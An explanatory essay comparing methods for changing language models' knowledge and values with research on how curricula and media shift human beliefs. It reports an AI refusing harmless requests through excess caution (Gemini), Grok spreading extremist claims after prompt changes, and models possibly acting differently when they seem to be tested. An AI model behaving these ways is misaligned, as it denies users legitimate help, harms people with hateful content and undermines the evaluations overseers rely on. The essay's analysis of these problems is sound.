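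Most tests of multilingual editing use translated facts, which may not resemble what people write in the other language. *CLM-Bench* (2026) starts from facts grounded in Chinese culture, and it too found clear inconsistencies between Chinese and English after editing. It also found that edits in the two languages add up without interfering with each other, at least in the one layer it examined. A developer could therefore edit each language separately, but would have to repeat the work for every language the model supports. *Editing Across Languages* (Durrani, Mousi and Dalvi, 2025) lists culturally specific languages among the least tested.

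Synthetic document fine-tuning may avoid the problem, since the claims it implanted from English documents also held in other languages.

### What developers have tried

In February 2024 Google temporarily stopped its Gemini app from generating images of people, after it had produced pictures of, for example, Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from 1943. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president, explained the failure in a company post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong* (2024). Google had tuned the system to show a range of people for requests like "football players", but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The system had also become more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests. The post doesn't explain how the tuning worked, so it's unclear whether Google used prompting, training or both. Google began to restore the feature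 about six months later, with a newer image model.

The chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, provides a clearer case of prompting. On 14 May 2025 it began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. The next day, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts, review changes more strictly and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

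Grok failed again in July, when it praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. This time xAI blamed an update, active for 16 hours, to the software around the model. The update had restored old instructions to be blunt, to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and to keep replies engaging. None of these instructions mentioned Jews or Hitler, but xAI said they led Grok to echo users' extremist posts.

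Between the two incidents, Musk proposed a much larger change. He wrote on X in June 2025 that xAI would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. Such a rewrite could cover customs and values that a list of triples would miss, but Grok would also introduce its own errors and leanings, and the new text might no longer contain the evidence needed to notice them.

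Anthropic trains its Claude models using a written description of the character and values it wants them to have. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes how this document replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, while keeping some firm rules. Claude uses the document to write training examples and rank possible responses, so the text affects the model's weights rather than serving only as a prompt.

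Anthropic prefers explanations partly because narrow rules can have side effects. A model trained to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when that doesn't help, might learn that it should protect itself first. Anthropic acknowledges in the post that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always match the document, but gives no before-and-after measurements. Side effects such as the reality drift described earlier are a real possibility.

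### Reach, precision and durability

Prompts can take effect across a whole service within minutes. In the tests of local knowledge, naming the country in the prompt worked better than any steering vector. Prompts are imprecise when their instructions are broad, as the Grok incidents show. Mistakes in a prompt are easy to reverse, but the instruction has to be included in every conversation.

Steering is just as reversible, because the effect ends when the software stops adding the vector. It works across tasks and languages and preserves more variety than naming a country does. But it requires access to the model's internal states, which companies with closed models rarely give outsiders. Current vectors are also too coarse to separate Turkey from Syria, or secular values from self-expression values.

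Training has the widest reach because it changes every copy of the model and needs no reminder in the prompt, but it is also the hardest method to target precisely and to undo. It is less clear how long trained values last. Later fine-tuning can erase edited facts, but Zhang and colleagues tested their language-adapted models only as released, and Anthropic's post doesn't report whether Claude's values survive further training on other material.

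## How do human narratives change, and do the changes reach models?

A country's narratives are the accounts of events, groups and values that its people share and repeat. Governments and broadcasters have long tried to change them, and their efforts suggest that schoolbooks and television can do so, whereas nobody can change a trained model's content in the same way. The effect on people is hard to test because a new curriculum or programme usually arrives along with many other changes, but in a few cases researchers have separated its effect from the rest.

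### New textbooks in China

Between 2004 and 2010 the Chinese government introduced a new politics curriculum in senior high schools. The Ministry of Education had said it wanted to give students "a correct worldview". Provinces switched in different years, and only for students starting high school, while those a year ahead finished with the old textbooks. *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) could therefore compare neighbouring year groups from the same province who had studied different textbooks.

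They surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University. To separate the textbooks' effect from other changes, they compared the difference between year groups in provinces that had switched with the difference between the same year groups elsewhere. If trust in officials rose by 0.3 points in the provinces that had switched and by 0.1 elsewhere, the estimated effect of the textbooks would be 0.2 points.

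Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more and thought bribery was less common. They saw China as more democratic, but were more sceptical of free markets and of democracy without limits. Most of these shifts were between 10% and 20% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. When students rated their trust in local government from 1 to 5, the most common answer was 3 under both curricula, but the share answering 4 was almost 12 percentage points higher under the new one.

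Cantoni and colleagues also calculated the persuasion rate, which is the share of people who take up a view after exposure, out of those who would not otherwise have held it. If 40% of students would hold a view under the old books and 45% hold it under the new ones, the rate is 5 out of the remaining 60, or about 8%. After three years of compulsory lessons with an exam at the end, the median rate across the survey questions was also 8%, although more than a quarter of the questions had rates above 20%. Earlier studies had estimated 3–8% for the American television channel Fox News.

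The government did not achieve all its aims. Students' sense of national identity and their views of ethnic minorities did not change significantly. Their support for protecting the environment, which the government wanted to raise, fell slightly if it changed at all. The students invested less in stocks and bonds, in line with their scepticism about markets, but their political activity showed no clear change.

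Students may have repeated what they were taught without believing it. The researchers therefore avoided questions that resembled exam questions, and the answers don't look rehearsed, since 65% of students gave their local government a 3 or lower. Trust in banks, charities and other bodies outside the government did not rise, which suggests that the effect came from what the books taught about officials. A bigger limitation is that the students all attended one elite university, and only 18.6% of those invited took part. The researchers later surveyed 347 students who had not answered the first time. The effects were in the same direction as in the first survey for 8 of 12 groups of questions, but were quite different for political behaviour and for views on whether ordinary people can judge their leaders.

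The reform gave each new year group a different text to learn from, without trying to change the minds of people who had already left school. This is closer to training a new model on different documents than to editing an existing one.

### A radio drama in Rwanda

Broadcasts can reach adults who have already formed their views. Radio had encouraged the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, and ten years later a non-governmental organisation, LaBenevolencija, produced a radio soap opera to promote reconciliation. *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn") was about two villages whose conflict resembled the one between Hutus and Tutsis, without naming either group.

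In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), Paluck tested the programme on 480 adults in 12 communities. She matched the communities in pairs and randomly chose one in each pair to hear *Musekeweya*, while the other heard a soap opera about health. Every month for a year, research assistants visited each community and played four 20-minute episodes to the group.

The programme taught that mass violence builds up gradually, that bystanders share responsibility for it and that people can recover from trauma. After a year, its listeners were no more likely to believe any of this than those who had heard the health programme, and were slightly less likely to believe in recovery from trauma. Both groups already agreed strongly that violence grows out of small acts, averaging 3.62 on a four-point scale, so that belief had little room to grow. But both tended to agree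 that violence comes suddenly, and a year of episodes contradicting this did not change their view. Many had lived through the genocide, and one participant said it had come "like a sudden rain".

The programme did change listeners' perception of social norms, meaning what people around them do or ought to do. Someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of advising their children to marry within their own group had about a 40% chance after hearing it. Listeners also agreed more that people should speak up when they disagree and talk about traumatic experiences.

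Their behaviour changed too. At the end of the year, each community received a stereo and a set of cassettes to share, and researchers discreetly recorded how people discussed what to do with them. Usually someone proposed handing everything to the local authority. The researchers counted seven dissenting opinions across the six communities that had heard *Musekeweya*, compared with one across the six that had heard the health programme.

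These numbers are small, and the line between norms and beliefs depends partly on how the researcher classifies statements. Paluck counted "It is naive to trust" as a norm but the view that intermarriage contributes to peace as a personal belief. Still, the listeners acted on a new norm without adopting the beliefs the programme taught alongside it, whereas edited models often state a new fact without using it.

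### Brazilian soap operas and family size

Television can also change behaviour over decades. Brazilian soap operas, or novelas, portrayed families much smaller than real ones. The network Globo produced most of them, and its signal reached different parts of the country in different years. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, compared births in areas with and without the signal and found that women in areas with it had significantly fewer children.

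In the 2008 version of the paper, which used census data from 1970 to 1991, La Ferrara and colleagues estimated the difference in a woman's yearly probability of giving birth at 0.6 percentage points. This was 6% of the average, about as much as two extra years of schooling would predict. The effect was largest for poorer women and for women in the middle and later childbearing years, so women were probably stopping having children sooner rather than starting later.

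Access to television alone doesn't explain the result. La Ferrara and colleagues also report that a rival network that showed imported programmes had no significant effect, and that parents in areas with Globo named children after characters in the novelas. But birth records show only what women did, not whether they came to think of a small family as ideal or just as something other people had.

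### What remains after a correction

The textbooks and the novelas presented a new picture without having to retract a particular claim. Retractions often work less well, and Ullrich Ecker and colleagues reviewed the evidence for this in *The psychological drivers of misinformation belief and its resistance to correction* (2022).

In a classic experiment, people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentions paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one says the cupboard was empty. Most readers remember the correction, but when asked why the fire produced so much smoke, many still mention the paint or the gas. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. A correction usually reduces people's reliance on a false claim, but seldom to the level of people who never read the claim.

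Ecker and colleagues discuss two explanations for why people keep relying on a claim after it has been corrected. People may not connect the correction firmly enough with the original story, which then stays intact in memory. Or they may remember both the claim and the correction, and the two compete when they are asked about the subject. Corrections work better when they supply another cause, such as arson in a story about a fire, because this fills the gap that the correction would otherwise leave. The review also found little support for the once popular idea that corrections often strengthen the false belief.

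The second explanation resembles what happens in edited models, where the old answer often survives and a suitable prompt can bring it back. The advice is also similar, since synthetic document fine-tuning worked best when varied documents gave reasons for a claim and described its consequences. These similarities in behaviour don't show that human memory and a network's weights store the old claim in the same way.

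### From state media to training text

News articles and government web pages end up in training data, so a government that controls what its people read may also influence models it has no access to. Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated this in six studies in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They looked for influence separate from developers' own interventions, such as xAI's changes to Grok.

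The researchers began with about 730,000 Chinese articles. Most were newspaper articles based on scripts from the central government, and the rest came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They searched for copies of this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset made from web pages. They counted two documents as a match if the documents shared enough five-word sequences.

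Of about 190 million documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had spread to other parts of the web.

Waight and colleagues point out that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. This comparison is slightly unfair because it counts copies of state text found anywhere on the web, but only Wikipedia's own pages. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, state text still outnumbered it by about 12 to 1.

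Companies rarely disclose what their models train on, so the researchers looked for signs that commercial models had seen the same material. They gave models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state text. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed 3% to 10% of these phrases almost word for word, and they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web no more often.

### Training on scripted news

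To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues did further training on Chinese documents with Llama 2 13B, whose original training data contained very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media about similar topics, and a third on general Chinese web text. They then gave all three the same chat training in English and used GPT-4o to compare their answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics with those of a model that had not been trained on the Chinese documents.

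After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave the more pro-government answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Training on unscripted news or general web text had a weaker effect in the same direction. The researchers also asked versions trained on 64,000 documents of each kind whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the version trained on general web text answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news described China as a democratic country.

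The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those whose writing shares tokens with simplified Chinese, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese.

The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, and 50% would mean no change. The experiment also gave the articles an advantage, because the model had relatively little other Chinese text to draw on and was trained on the articles last, when text tends to have more influence. A commercial model trained on the same articles among trillions of other tokens would probably change less. Waight and colleagues present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely it imitates commercial training.

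### The same question in two languages

Text in a language mainly affects a model's answers in that language, so if state media have influenced commercial models, those models should describe China more favourably in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each had come from. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions on other subjects, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

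Larger models showed a wider gap. With a language model as judge, these were the shares of questions about China for which the answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable:

| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet, 68.8% | Claude Opus, 88.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5, 72.6% | GPT-4o, 84.0% |

The researchers found the same pattern with questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. Language made no clear difference to how favourable answers about Britain and the United States were, but answers about Russia and North Korea were often more favourable in Chinese too.

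People writing in Chinese might be kinder to China even without state control, since people anywhere may defend their own country. In their last study, Waight and colleagues therefore looked at 37 other countries. At least 70% of the speakers of each country's national language live there, so domestic media probably supply much of the text about its politics. The researchers compared answers in that language with answers in English, and ranked the countries by the World Press Freedom Index.

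The less free a country's press, the more often the models' answers were more pro-government in the local language than in English. In countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly more critical in the local language. Ordinary national pride can't easily explain this, because it should appear in free countries too. The pattern also held with Spanish or Chinese instead of English, and didn't appear when the questions were about the United States or China. It is still a correlation, and countries with less press freedom differ in other ways, including their wealth and the amount of text available in their languages.

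Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is conclusive alone and that each result could have a more benign explanation. They argue that state media control best explains all six together. Training a commercial model twice, with and without state-influenced text, would settle the question, but outside researchers can't do this. They probably also undercounted state-influenced text, because they could trace articles the state had written but not all the writing those articles had influenced.

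The main tests used models from 2023 to early 2025. Waight and colleagues report that they replicated the phrase-completion, language and cross-country results on the newest models available at publication. Readers can explore the data on the paper's companion website.

DeepSeek-R1, from a company that the Chinese government regulates directly, gave more pro-China answers than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions. Regulating a developer directly may therefore have a stronger effect than controlling the media, although DeepSeek may also have trained on a larger share of Chinese text.

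Waight and colleagues think that the influence on foreign models has so far been a by-product of media control rather than its purpose. But state outlets usually keep their articles free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for theirs or sue AI companies for using them, so developers may find state text easier to collect. In a smaller test on national vaccination schedules, the researchers also found signs that public health information can shape models' answers in the same way as propaganda. They expect the effect to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot, words its main points consistently and writes in a language that has little other text and is used mostly in one country.

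### Do models update as people do?

A model that has learned a new claim may still handle it differently from how a person would. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026) concludes that models do not update knowledge as humans do.

They had GPT-4o arrange facts from economics, physics, history and biology into hierarchies, with broad concepts at the top and specific cases at the bottom. They then changed facts at each level in 13 models, with 1 to 123 billion weights, using AlphaEdit and ReLearn. ReLearn is an unlearning method that normally makes a model forget something, but they adapted it to replace the old fact with a new one. They used multiple-choice questions to test the models on the changed facts and others connected to them.

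According to Luo and colleagues, a person who revises a broad concept also revises the cases under it, while a change to one case stays local. They give the example of Pluto, whose reclassification as a dwarf planet spread to textbooks, lessons and other scientific explanations. The models didn't follow this pattern. AlphaEdit, an editing method, tended to alter related facts that should have stayed the same, and ReLearn, an unlearning method, often failed to carry a change through to facts that depended on it. In open-ended answers, the rate of unwanted spreading was 35% after editing and 15% after unlearning. Old knowledge survived at rates of 20% after editing and 35% after unlearning, and the rates of contradiction were 30% and 12%.

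Specific cases were easier to change than broad concepts. History was the hardest subject to change and sometimes barely changed even after many training examples. The paper is inconsistent about where the unwanted spreading was worst, naming the higher levels of the hierarchy in one place and the lower levels in another. Some scores were very low. In one comparison on Llama 3 8B with ten training examples, accuracy on the changed subject was 25% after editing, the same as guessing among four options, and 16.7% after unlearning. When a change has barely worked, its failure to spread is weak evidence of how the model connects its knowledge.

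The larger problem is that Luo and colleagues tested no people. They assume that people update their beliefs consistently, like the ideal reasoner in belief revision theory, but real people often don't. Readers of the warehouse story accept that the cupboard was empty and still blame the gas. The Pluto example is also about institutions, because committees and publishers rewrote the textbooks, while many adults probably still count nine planets. The study shows that edited models are inconsistent, but not that they are less consistent than people.

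### Changing a population and changing a model

Different people control changes to human narratives and changes to models. China's reform needed a ministry, new textbooks and trained teachers in almost every province. The Rwandan drama needed far less, but it still had to win an audience. The developer of a closed model can change it without persuading anyone, while users can influence it only through their own prompts. Anyone who has an open model's weights and enough computing power can make a changed copy, but this doesn't alter other people's copies.

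A developer's change also spreads faster. The ministry began preparing the curriculum in 2001, and the last provinces to adopt it had no graduates from it until 2013. Older adults never studied it. A new system prompt can reach every user of a chatbot the same day, and so can new weights once the developer has trained and tested them.

Media fall somewhere in between. A story has to appear online, and a developer has to collect it and train a new model on it. This can now happen within months, as it did with Claude Fable 5.1, but older text on the same subject may outweigh the new story for a while.

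After a population's narrative changes, the old account survives among older people, in private beliefs and in people's memory of claims that were later corrected. It also often remains in the weights of an edited model. A model trained from scratch does not inherit its predecessor's weights, but it learns the old account again if the old pages are still in its training text. A developer who keeps a copy of the original weights can completely undo a failed change, whereas a government cannot completely undo what a generation of students has been taught.

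It is easier to check whether a change has worked in a model than in people. Cantoni and colleagues could not observe what their students would have thought under the old curriculum, so they estimated it from other students. Researchers can ask a model the same thousand questions before and after a change, and can also examine its internal states. Both checks are imperfect, because a model can behave differently when it appears to be under test, just as a person may hide an opinion from an interviewer.

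The standards for changing people's beliefs and editing models differ even more than the methods. Social scientists regard a persuasion rate of 8% as substantial. An editing method that changed 8% of its target facts would count as a failure, and so would one that changed all of them but made the model worse at arithmetic. This difference explains part of the apparent contrast between people and models. Media and schools shift a population's average beliefs and leave most individuals where they were, while researchers who edit models try to change one exact answer in every context. Further training on a large body of text seems to produce average shifts in models too, as the experiment with scripted news suggests.

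A developer's change affects only that developer's models, whereas a country's media can influence every model that trains on its language. Readers of a state newspaper can see who published it, but a chatbot's answer usually doesn't show that its wording comes from a government script. Waight and colleagues found that, in a sample of political requests that Chinese-speaking users made to ChatGPT, half asked it to write something, most often a school essay or a document for work. Some of that writing will probably end up on the web, where developers collect training text, so the government's wording may reach later models too.
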